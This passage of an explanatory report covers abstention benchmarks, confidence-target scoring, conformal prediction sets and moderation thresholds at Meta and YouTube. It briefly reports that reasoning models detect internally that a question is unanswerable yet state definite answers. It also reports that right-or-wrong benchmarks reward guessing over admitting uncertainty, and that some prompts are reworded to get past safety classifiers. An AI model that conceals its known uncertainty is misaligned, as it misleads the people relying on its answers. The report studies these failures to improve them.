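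The main measure was recall, the share of questions requiring abstention on which a model abstained. It ranged from near-perfect on one set of unknowable questions to near zero on a set of medical questions. Among Llama models with 8 billion to 405 billion parameters, size made almost no difference.

Training models to reason at length made them worse at abstaining. In a comparison of two reasoning models with the ordinary models they came from, abstention fell by 24% on average, even though accuracy on answerable questions rose. The models' reasoning often contained doubts, but their final answers were definite. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models detect internally that a problem has no solution but don't report this in their answers.

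These results describe models from 2024 and early 2025, such as GPT-4o and o1, and newer ones may do better. The scoring is also imperfect, since a small language model classified each answer as an abstention or not, and its labels matched human labels 88% of the time. A system prompt describing when to abstain raised recall with little loss of precision, so part of the failure was due to the instructions the models were given.

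AbstentionBench labels questions as answerable or unanswerable, and a model that says "I don't know" to an answerable question has abstained wrongly, even if its best guess would have been false. This differs from selective risk, under which a classifier should abstain when its best guess would be false.

Later projects vary the questions or the training. According to the overview in *EARS* (2026), RefusalBench rewords answerable questions in controlled ways to make them uncertain, and Abstain-R1 trains models to abstain and then ask for clarification. *EARS* cautions that artificially altered questions may not resemble what users ask. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) reused 8,220 prompts from AbstentionBench, 44.7% of them unanswerable, and added a sentence to each stating the size of the model's reward for abstaining.

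### Scoring answers against a confidence target

Stating the reward matters because ordinary tests give models no reason to abstain. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine graded answers as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". Under such grading, a guess can earn a point but an abstention cannot, so a model that always guesses will outscore an equally knowledgeable one that abstains when unsure.

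They propose putting a confidence target, t, in the instructions. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If the model's answer has a probability q of being correct, its expected score is

q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t).

Multiplying by 1 − t turns this into q(1 − t) − (1 − q)t, which simplifies to q − t. Answering therefore beats abstaining exactly when q is greater than t.

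This is Chow's rule with points in place of costs. A correct answer costs −1, an abstention costs 0 and an error costs t/(1 − t). Putting these into the general formula for the rejection cost gives c = 1/(1 + t/(1 − t)) = 1 − t, so Chow's threshold, 1 − c, is t.

| Confidence target | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score of an answer that is 80% likely to be right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 |
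| 0.75 | 3 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −1.0 |

(The paper prints a penalty of 2 for a target of 0.75, but its own formula gives 3.)

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) developed the proposal further in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, describes a version in which a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention t, which leads to the same threshold. Four frontier models abstained more as t rose, but at targets of 0.75 and 0.9, all four scored worse than they would have by abstaining on every question.

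Moon tested whether smaller open models follow the stated number, using short factual questions and 12 versions of models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The models responded to the wording of the prompt and hardly at all to the number. At a target of 0.75, they abstained on 20% of the questions on average. Adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" raised this to 91%. With that line, raising the target from 0.5 to 0.9 should have increased abstention but instead lowered it by less than one percentage point. Abstention was already so high that it had little room to rise, but without the line it also fell as the target went up.

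Training helped only partly. Moon trained one model, OLMo 3 7B, to follow targets of 0.5 and 0.9. At a target of 0.3, which was not used in training, it answered 17% of the questions, fewer than the 31% it answered at the stricter target of 0.5. When he added "Keep your reply to a few words" at a target of 0.75, the share it answered rose from 1% to more than 90%.

Applying the threshold outside the model worked better. Moon asked each model how likely its own answer was to be correct, recalibrated those estimates on labelled questions, and kept only the answers whose recalibrated estimate was above the target. The results followed an ordinary risk–coverage curve. As the target rose from 0.5 to 0.75 and 0.9, coverage fell from 46% to 17% and then 4%, while accuracy on the remaining answers rose from 71% to 82% and then 89%.

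These results came from recalibrating on the same mix of questions that the models then answered. Moon also recalibrated on TriviaQA and applied the threshold to PopQA, which covers both famous and obscure subjects. At a target of 0.75, the system answered 29% of the questions and scored worse than if it had abstained on every question.

Confidence targets also require an answer key. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of an error doesn't account for context missing from the prompt, such as when someone asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets an answer about mobiles. To grade a guard model against a confidence target on the boxer's photograph, whoever wrote the key would first have to decide whether the picture was graphic.

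## Conformal prediction sets that contain both "safe" and "harmful"

Conformal prediction lets a classifier return both labels when it cannot choose between them. It turns the classifier's scores into a prediction set, a set of labels built to contain the true one with a probability the designer chooses. With two labels, the set can be "safe" alone, "harmful" alone, both or neither. If a platform acts automatically on single-label sets and sends two-label sets to reviewers, the two-label cases form a review band.

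*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) traces the method to work by Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and colleagues between 1996 and 1999. The most widely used version, split conformal prediction, dates from 2002. It works with any trained classifier if the designer has some labelled cases that the classifier did not see in training.

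### From 99 labelled posts to a cutoff

Suppose a platform has held back 99 labelled posts and will accept sets that miss the true label 10% of the time. The procedure has three steps:

1. Give each held-out post a nonconformity score, which is 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to the true label. A harmful post that the classifier thought 90% likely to be harmful gets 0.1. One that it thought only 20% likely to be harmful gets 0.8.
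2. Sort these 99 numbers and take the 90th smallest as the cutoff, q. In general, with n held-out cases and an error rate of α, the position is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Here that is 100 × 0.9 = 90.
3. For a new post, include every label that has a probability of at least 1 − q.

If q is 0.8, a label needs a probability of at least 0.2 to enter the prediction set. "Harmful" qualifies when the post's score is 0.2 or more, and "safe" qualifies when the score is 0.8 or less. The set for every post that scores between 0.2 and 0.8 therefore contains both labels.

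Of the ten posts used earlier to draw a risk–coverage curve, four would get both labels: the stabbing in a dark street, the boxer's face, the street fight and the pomegranates. The other six would get one label each.

Chow's rule gives the same band when a review costs a fifth as much as an error. But the edges of the conformal band depend on the classifier's mistakes on the held-out posts, so q would still be 0.8 if reviewers' wages doubled.

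### What the guarantee promises

Conformal prediction guarantees that the set contains the true label with a probability of at least 1 − α. Conformal researchers call this probability "coverage", but "set coverage" is clearer because "coverage" already has another meaning in selective classification.

The guarantee requires the held-out posts and the new post to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution meet this condition. With 99 held-out posts and no tied scores, the nonconformity score of the new post's true label is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st (lowest) to 100th. The set contains the true label when that score ranks from 1st to 90th, which has a probability of 90%.

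This argument doesn't require the classifier to be accurate or its scores to be calibrated. A classifier that assigned random scores between 0 and 1 would also reach 90% coverage. Its q would be about 0.9, so about 80% of posts would get both labels, and the rest would get a single label that was right half the time.

Like selective risk, the 90% coverage is an average. Angelopoulos and Bates imagine a population in which 90% of people belong to group A and 10% to group B. Prediction sets that always contain the true label for group A and never contain it for group B have 90% coverage. Guaranteeing coverage for each individual case is impossible in general without further assumptions about the data.

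The average is also taken over possible held-out samples. With only 99 held-out posts, the long-run set coverage of a particular cutoff has a standard deviation of about three percentage points, so a platform that ran the procedure once could easily get 87% coverage. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend about 1,000 held-out cases, which usually gives coverage between 88% and 92%.

A bigger problem for moderation is that the error rate on posts the platform decides automatically can exceed the target. A set with both labels always contains the right one, so all the misses fall on those posts. In the ten-post example, the only miss is the horror-film make-up post. One miss in ten meets the 10% target, but the platform decided only six posts automatically, so its error rate on those is 17%. A platform that wants to limit that rate needs a selective-risk guarantee like Geifman and El-Yaniv's.

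A war that changes what people post breaks exchangeability, just as it voids a selective-risk guarantee. Weighted conformal prediction can correct for a known change in the inputs by giving more weight to held-out cases that resemble the new ones. It assumes that the relation between posts and labels has stayed the same, so it does not help when the platform rewrites its rule, and the platform then has to relabel the held-out posts.

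### The same rule with a better classifier

Suppose the platform trains a better classifier and repeats the procedure on the same 99 posts, and q comes out at 0.4. A label now needs a probability of at least 0.6. The two probabilities add up to 1, so no post can get both labels. Posts that score between 0.4 and 0.6 get neither.

| Score for "harmful" | Set when q = 0.8 | Set when q = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
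| Below 0.2 | safe | safe |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | both | safe |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | both | neither |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | both | harmful |
| Above 0.8 | harmful | harmful |

The old classifier gave the boxer's photograph both labels. Under the same policy wording, the new one might give it "safe", "harmful" or an empty set, but it cannot give it both. So a two-label set, like a wide band under Chow's rule, does not show that a policy is vague, and the absence of such sets does not show that it is precise.

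Two-label sets depend on whether the classifier meets the error target unaided. A held-out post has a nonconformity score above 0.5 only if the classifier's best guess was wrong, so q can exceed 0.5 only if the classifier got at least ten of the 99 posts wrong. If it made nine mistakes or fewer, its single labels already meet the 10% target and there are no two-label sets. The platform could also eliminate two-label sets by tolerating more errors, without changing the classifier.

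Every held-out post had one label or the other, but the better classifier still produces some empty sets because its best guess alone is right more than 90% of the time, and the procedure targets 90% coverage. An empty set never contains the correct label, so a few of them bring coverage down toward the target.

A platform could send the empty sets to reviewers, which would create a review band from 0.4 to 0.6. *Least Ambiguous Set-Valued Classifiers with Bounded Error Levels* (2016) offers two ways of filling them instead. One uses an ordinary classifier's label. The other gradually lowers the probability required for each label, adding as little ambiguity as possible, until every case has a label. The second method can uncover further ambiguous cases when there are many classes. With two labels, it stops when the two required probabilities add up to 1, which leaves a single threshold and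 no review band.

### Separate cutoffs for labels and groups

If only 5% of posts are harmful, a system that returns "safe" for every post would have 95% coverage but miss every violation. Class-conditional conformal prediction prevents this by computing one cutoff from the harmful held-out posts and another from the safe ones, so that the coverage guarantee holds separately for each true label.

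Using a separate cutoff for each label can move the review band a long way. If the cutoff is 0.9 for "harmful" and 0.3 for "safe", a post gets the "harmful" label when its probability of being harmful is at least 0.1, and the "safe" label when its probability of being safe is at least 0.7. Posts with a harmful probability between 0.1 and 0.3 get both labels. The pomegranate video, at 0.55, gets only "harmful", so the platform removes it without a review.

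Rare labels also need more data. With five harmful posts among the 99, the formula sets the cutoff at the sixth smallest of five numbers, which doesn't exist, so the platform has to put "harmful" in every set. At a 10% error rate, it needs at least nine harmful posts before it can leave the label out of any set.

Angelopoulos and Bates give a one-sided version for comments on Wikipedia talk pages, using only non-toxic comments to set the threshold. They limited false flags to 10% of non-toxic comments, and the system caught 70% of the toxic ones. One of the false flags was an Italian user's complaint that Wikipedia was ridiculous for a free encyclopedia. The method guarantees only the 10% limit, and the share of toxic comments it catches depends on how well the classifier ranks comments.

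Group-conditional prediction computes a separate cutoff for each group, such as each language. This is simpler than separating by label because the platform can usually observe a new post's language, whereas it has to test each possible label against that label's cutoff. Groups can still be treated unequally when their sets have equal coverage. If the classifier is worse at Tamil than at English, Tamil posts will tend to have a higher cutoff and more two-label sets, so more of them will wait for a reviewer.

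### Limiting losses other than a missed label

A post can break several rules at once, and a prediction set that includes two of three broken rules is better than one that includes none. Conformal risk control accounts for these partial misses by limiting an average loss, such as the share of broken rules left out of the set.

The designer adjusts a threshold until the average loss on the held-out cases is at or below α − (B − α)/n, where B is the largest possible loss. With 99 cases, a 10% target and a maximum loss of 1, this limit is about 0.091. If the loss is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, the limit allows nine misses, and the cutoff is again the 90th smallest nonconformity score.

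The loss must never increase as the sets grow. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) constructs a loss that breaks this condition and has an expected value arbitrarily close to the maximum. Selective risk also breaks it, because the risk–coverage curve can both rise and fall. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) shows that the proof depends on stability, which roughly means that leaving out one case hardly changes the result. A loss that never increases as the sets grow ensures stability, but other losses can have it too.

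### When the experts disagree about the true label

Everything so far assumes that each held-out case has one true label, but in practice that label is often a majority vote. Stutz, Guha Roy and colleagues (2023) studied what the vote leaves out in *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth*, using photographs of skin conditions. Each dermatologist ranked the conditions they thought plausible, out of 419 possible ones, and the researchers combined these rankings into a weight for each condition.

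The first test used ordinary conformal prediction on the top-weighted condition, with a coverage target of 73%. The prediction sets met the target for that condition but captured only 62% of the experts' total weight. Some sets left out serious conditions, such as melanoma, that experts had listed.

Their remedy, Monte Carlo conformal prediction, makes several copies of each held-out case and draws a label for each copy in proportion to the experts' weights. Suppose six of ten reviewers call a video of a cut harmful, four call it safe, and the classifier gives "harmful" a score of 0.9. A majority vote produces one nonconformity score of 0.1. Ten copies would produce about six scores of 0.1 and four of 0.9, and the higher scores raise q.

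With ten copies per case, the skin-condition sets captured the intended 73% of the weight on average. They also grew from 2.66 conditions to 4.57.

The formal guarantee is weaker than this result. Copies of the same case are not exchangeable with a new one, so Stutz and colleagues could guarantee only 1 − 2α coverage when using several copies of each case, which is 46% at their target. A second version of their method gets very close to 1 − α by using part of the held-out data for a correction. *E-Values Expand the Scope of Conformal Prediction* (2025) obtains the full 1 − α by replacing the p-values in the original proof with e-values, a different measure of evidence.

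This is an improvement for vague rules, because the procedure no longer treats a six-to-four vote as settled. But a two-label set still isn't a reliable sign that reviewers disagree about a post. The higher q applies to every post, so reviewers' disagreement about cuts also widens the two-label band for pomegranates. The coverage target is also still an average, so if reviewers split nine to one on every post, a system that returned only the majority label would meet a 90% target without producing any two-label sets.

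### Moderation and guard models

*A Collaborative Content Moderation Framework for Toxicity Detection* (Villate-Castillo, Del Ser and Sanz, 2024) describes a model that classifies a comment as toxic or not and separately predicts how much annotators would disagree about it, from 0 for a unanimous vote to 1 for an even split. A six-to-four vote gets 0.8. The conformal methods target 90% coverage. A comment goes to a moderator if its conformal prediction set contains both labels, or if the conformal interval for its predicted disagreement exceeds a threshold that moderators can adjust.

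The second trigger is useful because conformal prediction can't add information that the score lacks. With two labels and a fixed cutoff, the set depends only on the score. Yadav found that a cheap model's confidence was no better than chance at identifying the comments raters disagreed on most, and applying a conformal procedure to that confidence wouldn't change the ranking. Predicted disagreement doesn't measure only vagueness, though. Villate-Castillo and colleagues note that annotators also disagree because of carelessness or missing information.

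The number of cases a system defers depends on the size of its prediction sets. *Prune 'n Predict* (2025) tested this on multiple-choice questions, passing a question to a person whenever a language model's set exceeded a chosen size. A method for producing smaller sets reduced deferrals on 15-option questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, with similar or better accuracy on the questions the model answered itself. It made a negligible difference on ten-option questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test. The setup assumed that the person always answered correctly. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) instead includes the reviewer's error rate, combining it with class-conditional sets and the cost of a review to derive the points at which deferring a case becomes worthwhile.

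According to *C-SafeGen* (2026), using conformal methods to certify the safety of language models is new. In its system, a guard model checks each claim in an answer as the assistant writes it, and conformal methods put an upper bound on the risk of unsafe output. If the writing stalls because too many claims fail the check, the system switches to a safer way of generating text and tries again, so no person has to step in.

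*Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) applies prediction sets to user prompts. The researchers trained a small classifier on plainly worded prompts, with one label for safe prompts and 13 for kinds of risk. Its accuracy was 79% on plain prompts and 59% on prompts reworded to get past a safeguard. Set coverage stayed above the method's theoretical bound, but the reworded prompts needed larger sets to reach the same coverage.

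With 14 labels, the size of a set doesn't reliably show whether a person should review the prompt. If a set contains "safe" and one kind of risk, it is unclear whether the assistant should answer, but if it contains two kinds of risk and the assistant refuses both, the system can refuse the prompt without review. Sending every set with more than one label to review would therefore waste reviewers' time.

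## Allow, review and block tiers on large platforms

On a large platform, the review band is one stage in a longer process. Automatic checks settle most posts before anyone reviews them, and users can reopen a decision by reporting a post or appealing its removal. Suppose someone uploads the street fight video to Facebook and a classifier scores it 0.6. Meta does not publish its thresholds, so assume again that the platform allows posts below 0.3 and removes posts above 0.8.

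### One video's route through Facebook

A platform can check an upload against files it has already banned before any classifier scores it. It computes a digital fingerprint of the upload, called a hash, and looks for a match among the hashes of the banned files. Nobody has to decide again whether a matching file is "graphic", because someone decided that when the first copy was added to the collection. If that person was wrong, though, the system will remove every later copy of a harmless video. The street fight video is new, so it matches nothing and goes on to the classifiers.

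Meta (2024) explains that most posts either clearly violate its policies or clearly don't. People review the harder cases, which Meta describes as posts with unclear sentiment, complex language or imagery that depends too much on context. Those descriptions cover request ambiguity and classifier uncertainty but not policy vagueness, so they leave out posts like the boxer's photograph.

At 0.6, the street fight video joins the review queue. According to Meta's *How technology helps prioritize review* (2022), software routes it to reviewers with the right language and expertise and ranks it against the other posts in the queue. The ranking depends on how much harm a post could do, how fast people are sharing it and how likely it is to break the rules. A fast-spreading video that scores 0.75 will therefore usually come ahead of an obscure one that scores 0.5, even though the classifier is less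 sure about the obscure one. Meta says it ranks posts this way because reviewers used to spend most of their time on posts users had reported, many of them mild or plainly harmless.

A reviewer can keep a video, remove it or pass it to specialists on Meta's operations and policy teams. Meta sometimes gives reviewers extra information, for example that a word with a history as a slur can also be a form of self-empowerment.

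Meta then uses the reviewer's decision to train its classifiers. If reviewers mostly remove pictures like the boxer's, the classifier will learn to score such pictures highly, and eventually Meta's systems may remove them without review, even though the published rule is as unclear about them as before.

If the video had scored 0.2, it would have stayed up without review. Viewers could still report it, but a person doesn't review every report, because Meta's technology handles reports about posts it can analyse by itself.

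Outsiders can't work out where these tiers begin. Meta describes them with phrases such as "near-certain" and "highly confident", but gives no number for any policy and doesn't say how many posts fall between the thresholds. It usually discloses no more than whether it has raised or lowered a threshold.

### Meta's higher thresholds in 2025

In January 2025, Meta executive Joel Kaplan announced in a post titled "More speech, fewer mistakes" that the company was dropping most demotions of posts that its systems predicted "might violate" its standards. He wrote that Meta had been demoting too many of these posts and would require greater confidence for the remaining demotions. He did not specify which demotions would end. Platformer's *Meta just flipped the switch that prevents misinformation from spreading* quotes his passage on demotion.

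Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) describes how the company changed its approach to removing content. In December 2024 it was removing millions of items a day, and it estimated that one or two in every ten of those removals might have been mistakes, not counting its actions against large-scale spam. It then audited its automated systems, turned off those that made too many mistakes, raised thresholds and, in some cases, required several layers of review before a removal. Meta kept searching proactively for illegal and severe violations, but for milder ones it would rely more on users to report a post first.

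Suppose the removal threshold rose from 0.8 to 0.9. A post that scored 0.85 for a possible terrorism violation would now go to a reviewer instead of being removed automatically. A post with the same score for possible bullying might stay up until someone reported it. Raising the threshold therefore widens the review tier for some rules and the allow tier for others.

Both changes fit the cost model behind Chow's rule. With a review cost of 1, doubling the cost of a false block from 4 to 8 raises the upper edge of the band from 0.75 to 0.875, so a company that is more concerned about wrongful removals should require more confidence before blocking. Waiting for user reports fits a lower cost for missed violations, and halving that cost from 10 to 5 raises the lower edge from 0.10 to 0.20. In October 2023, Meta had lowered its removal thresholds for violent posts from Israel and Gaza.

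### What Meta's error figures measure

Meta reported that its enforcement mistakes in the United States fell by half between the end of 2024 and the end of March 2025. Its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) reported that the reduction had passed 75% by August.

Social Media Today's *Meta Outlines Latest Data on Content Removals and Fake Accounts* points out that a company that removes fewer posts will make fewer wrongful removals, even if its judgment stays the same. Suppose a platform used to remove 1,000 posts a day, 150 of them wrongly, and now removes 400, 36 of them wrongly. Its wrongful removals have fallen by 76%, but the share of removals that are wrong has only dropped from 15% to 9%. Most of the fall in wrongful removals therefore came from removing fewer posts.

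Precision, the share of removals that are correct, avoids this problem. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gave the company's first global figures for precision, which were more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. At the end of June 2026, precision was about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). In between, a bug more than doubled the number of false positives for what Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) calls "a very brief period".

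These figures cover all removals, so they don't separate the automatic tier from decisions by reviewers. They are also averages, so even with a precision of 91%, one in four posts just above the removal threshold could be harmless if the system is nearly always right about posts with higher scores. Meta adds that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of everything people posted, but that limit would allow up to 100 million mistakes for every 100 billion posts.

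Precision does not count missed violations. For those, Meta publishes prevalence, its estimate of the share of views that go to rule-breaking content. Its prevalence figures for violent and graphic content on Facebook have changed considerably since Meta raised its thresholds.

| Quarter | Prevalence on Facebook | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| Q1 2025 | about 0.09% | More sharing of such content, and work to reduce mistakes |
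| Q3 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely changes in reviewer training and review procedures |
| Q4 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to automatic detection |
| Q2 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

Meta estimates prevalence from samples that people label, and in the third quarter of 2025 it changed how it trained those people, so the table is not good evidence that higher thresholds tripled the amount of graphic content. The new training may have corrected plain misreadings of the rule, and it may also have changed which cuts labelers counted as graphic. When a rule is this vague, the measured rate of violations depends partly on how labelers interpret it, and the same is presumably true of precision. Meta said in March 2026 that it had begun using AI to help measure prevalence, which could shift the figures again.

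### YouTube's limit for public-interest videos

YouTube has changed a different kind of threshold, the share of a video "in the public interest" that can break the platform's rules before moderators remove it. The Star's *YouTube loosens rules guiding the moderation of videos* (2025), a reprint of a June 2025 New York Times article, draws on training material that YouTube gave its moderators but did not publish. Until December 2024, moderators removed such a video if a quarter of it broke the rules. From December 18, it could stay up even if half of it did.

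YouTube's limit applies to the share of a video that breaks its rules, whereas Meta's thresholds apply to a system's confidence that a post breaks a rule. A classifier could be certain that 40% of a campaign rally video breaks YouTube's rules, and the video would still stay up. YouTube had in effect changed the rule that moderators apply to these videos.

Applying the precise fraction also depends on vague terms. YouTube's idea of the public interest covers discussion of elections, race, gender, immigration, censorship and "other issues", and moderators have to decide how much of a conversation counts as offending. The training examples suggest that these judgments may matter more than the fraction. One example was a 43-minute video about cabinet hearings that contained a slur against a transgender person. In another, more than three hours long, a South Korean commentator imagined the country's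 former president in a guillotine. A single slur or remark would take up far less than a quarter of either video, so both would presumably have met the old limit too. YouTube kept the guillotine video up because most of it discussed the president's impeachment and arrest, and because it considered the wish for his execution "not feasible".

YouTube told moderators who were unsure about a video to refer it to their superiors instead of removing it. Here, a moderator's doubt triggers the middle tier, and the video stays available during review. The looser limit did not reduce removals in every category. In the first three months of 2025, YouTube removed 192,586 videos for hateful and abusive content, 22% more than a year earlier. A YouTube spokesperson described the new guidance as a routine update to its exceptions.

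### Language models as second reviewers

In May 2025, Meta reported that it was using large language models trained on its rules to take posts out of its review queue when it was highly confident that they broke none. Such a model could clear the pomegranate video and leave reviewers more time for the street fight. The models could only clear posts, so the likely downside was that some violations would never reach a reviewer.

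In March 2026, Meta announced that over the next few years more advanced AI systems would take on work such as "repetitive reviews of graphic content", and that it would rely less on outside contractors (Meta, 2026). People would still make the riskiest decisions, such as those about appeals against disabled accounts and reports to the police. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) names the consulting firm Accenture as one of the companies that have supplied reviewers.

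Meta reported in March that, in early tests, its new systems caught twice as much content soliciting adults for sex as its review teams did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. The company did not publish the number of posts tested or the reviewers' original error rate. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, quotes a later company statement that the systems make 13% fewer mistakes than people on average and find 10% more violations. The March figures covered only one type of content, so they were a poor guide to the average.

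Before deploying an AI system, Meta compares its decisions with those of the company's most experienced reviewers, according to *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026). Agreement with an expert means that the system is right about the pomegranate video, but for the boxer's photograph it means only that the system draws the line where the expert would. Meta expects AI to make enforcement more consistent, which would benefit users because the decision on a picture would no longer depend on which reviewer saw it. But the company would be applying one reading of a vague rule millions of times without having written that reading into the rule.

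By the middle of 2026, language models were handling about half of the review requests at Meta that once went to people, according to Financial Times reporting summarized in The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* and heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026). Meta planned to raise that share to about 90% for some types of content by the end of the year. The Financial Times expected this to save billions of dollars a year, but Meta disputed that cost was the reason and pointed to quality.

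In the simple cost model, cheaper review should widen the band. If a review by a language model costs 0.1 instead of 1, and the cost of each error stays the same, the band grows from 0.10–0.75 to 0.01–0.975, so nearly every post about which there is any doubt should be reviewed. This assumes the reviewer is always right. A language model with the same blind spots as the first classifier would add less, because it would tend to repeat the mistakes it is supposed to catch.

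Meta employees who spoke to the Guardian in November 2026 described its moderation much less favorably than the company did in reporting its tests. They described "skeleton teams", some about half their former size, and AI systems that miss nuance, especially outside English, and remove legitimate posts. *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) also cites the monitoring group Repro Uncensored, which recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026. These counts can't establish an error rate, because they depend on which takedowns came to the group's attention and some may have been justified. The employees' complaints and Meta's figures could both be accurate, because a system can improve on average while getting worse in particular languages. Meta could make this testable by publishing its precision for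 each language.

### Appeals and the limits on automation

European Union law restricts automation mainly at the appeal stage. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, lets a platform remove a post automatically, so a platform could drop its review band and still comply. But Article 20 requires platforms to let users complain for free through an internal system for at least six months after a decision. Under Article 20(6), platforms must decide those complaints under the supervision of "appropriately qualified staff", not solely by automated means.

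For complaints it covers, Article 20(6) appears to forbid automatic rejections like the one in the Al-Shifa case. It is less clear how much an employee must do to supervise a decision. Reconsidering each post is enough, but approving automatic rejections in batches of a thousand after checking ten of them is a borderline case.

In March 2026, Meta promised that people will make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts. For individual posts, it promises only that users can still appeal. The EU rule applies to both, so a European user whose photograph Meta removes has a claim to human involvement that Meta has not promised users elsewhere.

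Article 17 of the Act also entitles users to learn whether a platform used automated means to reach a decision about their post. Article 15 requires platforms to report the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation, and how many complaints led them to reverse a decision. Neither article requires platforms to publish their thresholds. In 2026 Meta began issuing its own enforcement reports twice a year instead of quarterly, to match the timing of its reports under the Act.

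Reversal counts are an incomplete measure of error. Meta reported that users appealed less content in early 2025 and that it restored less. It may have made fewer mistakes, or it may only have removed fewer posts. The counts also leave out users who give up on getting a wrong decision corrected, and the employees who spoke to the Guardian said that users now find this harder to do.

Appeals can still catch mistakes that a review band cannot. The horror-film make-up video scored 0.88, so a platform with a removal threshold of 0.8 would take it down without review. The make-up artist knows that the blood is fake and can appeal.

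## Sizing the review band against staff, delay and reviewer error

The cost model behind Chow's rule has so far assumed that reviewers are always available and always right. Under that assumption, with costs of 10 for a missed violation, 4 for a false block and 1 for a review, the platform should review every post whose probability p of breaking the rule is between 0.10 and 0.75. That band may contain more posts than the reviewers can handle.

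### More posts than reviewers

Suppose the band yields 30,000 posts a day but the staff can review only 20,000. The platform has to leave 10,000 posts unreviewed, and it should choose those for which a review does the least good. Without a review, the platform makes the automatic decision with the lower expected loss, which is the smaller of pM and (1 − p)F. A review removes that loss, which is smallest at the two edges of the band, so the platform should leave out the posts at the edges first.

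Trimming the edges has the same effect as raising the price of a review. In the formulas for the edges, replace r with r + λ and raise λ until the band holds 20,000 posts:

(r + λ)/M < p < 1 − (r + λ)/F.

Economists call λ a shadow price. It measures how much the platform would save if it could do one more review a day, after paying for that review.

The size of λ depends on how many posts there are at each score. If the 30,000 posts are spread evenly across the band, its width has to fall by a third, from 0.65 to about 0.43. The width is 1 − 0.35(r + λ), so r + λ has to be about 1.62 and λ about 0.62. The band then runs from 0.162 to 0.595. The pomegranate video, at 0.55, still gets a review, but the street fight video, at 0.60, now comes down automatically.

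Of the 10,000 posts that are no longer reviewed, about 2,900 stay up and 7,100 come down, because the upper edge of the band moves two and a half times as fast as the lower one. On a real platform, harmless posts far outnumber violations, so more of the posts dropped from review would probably be at the lower edge.

While the limit binds, reviewers' wages have no effect on the band. If r fell to 0.5, λ would rise to 1.12 and the band's edges would not move. They would move only if reviewers had more time or there were fewer doubtful posts.

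### Queues and waiting time

A review band is too wide if the posts it sends to reviewers take up all their working time on average. Posts arrive unevenly, so reviewers need spare time to clear the backlog that builds up during busy periods.

*QUEST* (Makhijani, Shah and colleagues, 2021) describes a simulator that Facebook built to predict such backlogs. Many standard formulas for queues, such as those for call centres, assume steady arrivals and enough staff, and Facebook had neither. The formulas also require knowing in advance how much harm a wait will do, but that depends on how many people see the waiting post and how severe it turns out to be. Experiments were difficult too, since reviewers work on several queues and a change to one affects the others.

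QUEST replays past work event by event. Its inputs include each job's classifier score, final label and review time, and the growth in the post's views. They also include when each reviewer logged in and out, and which jobs they were qualified to do. Each simulated queue keeps its jobs in order of importance, and each simulated reviewer takes the most important job open to them. Jobs can also move to another queue, or pause and return later. Facebook can resample the data to test what would happen if an election brought a surge of posts or if some reviewers were unavailable.

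The outputs include the peak number of open jobs in each queue and utilization, the share of reviewers' available time spent handling jobs. Facebook also calculates a "review value" for each job, which compares the harm a review would prevent with the effort it would take.

In a small example, Facebook considered giving a second queue to reviewers in Texas who already handled one. The work would rise about 3%, from 1,601 hours to 1,653, while the available reviewer hours stayed at 1,660. Utilization would rise from 96.4% to 99.6%, leaving reviewers seven spare hours instead of 59. As a result, the average time from a job's arrival to its decision would increase about sevenfold, from 189 seconds to 1,343. Facebook generated the paper's graphs from simulated data and disguised their scales, so the example is better evidence of how suddenly queues lengthen than of the company's real waiting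 times.

If the invented platform's queue behaved the same way, reviewing 19,900 posts a day instead of 19,300 would make the average wait seven times as long. The platform should probably aim for 19,300.

Waiting also reduces what a review is worth, since a post can do most of its harm before anyone looks at it. Let d be the share of a post's views that would come before the review. In the meantime the platform leaves the post up or hides it, whichever has the lower expected cost, and the review can save only the remaining 1 − d of that cost. Review is worthwhile when

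(1 − d) × (the smaller of pM and (1 − p)F) > r.

Dividing both sides by 1 − d shows that the wait raises the effective cost of a review to r/(1 − d). If half the views occur before the review, its effective cost doubles and the band shrinks to 0.20–0.50. The band closes once 65% of the views occur before the review.

### Letting the queue set the band

*Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) proposes a rule that widens or narrows the review band as the queue changes. In its model, a classifier assigns each new post to one of K types, using the features it can detect. Each post has a cost for every period it stays up, positive if the post is harmful and negative if it is benign. The classifier can learn how costs are distributed within a type, but it can't see the cost of a particular post, which may depend on context such as the surrounding thread.

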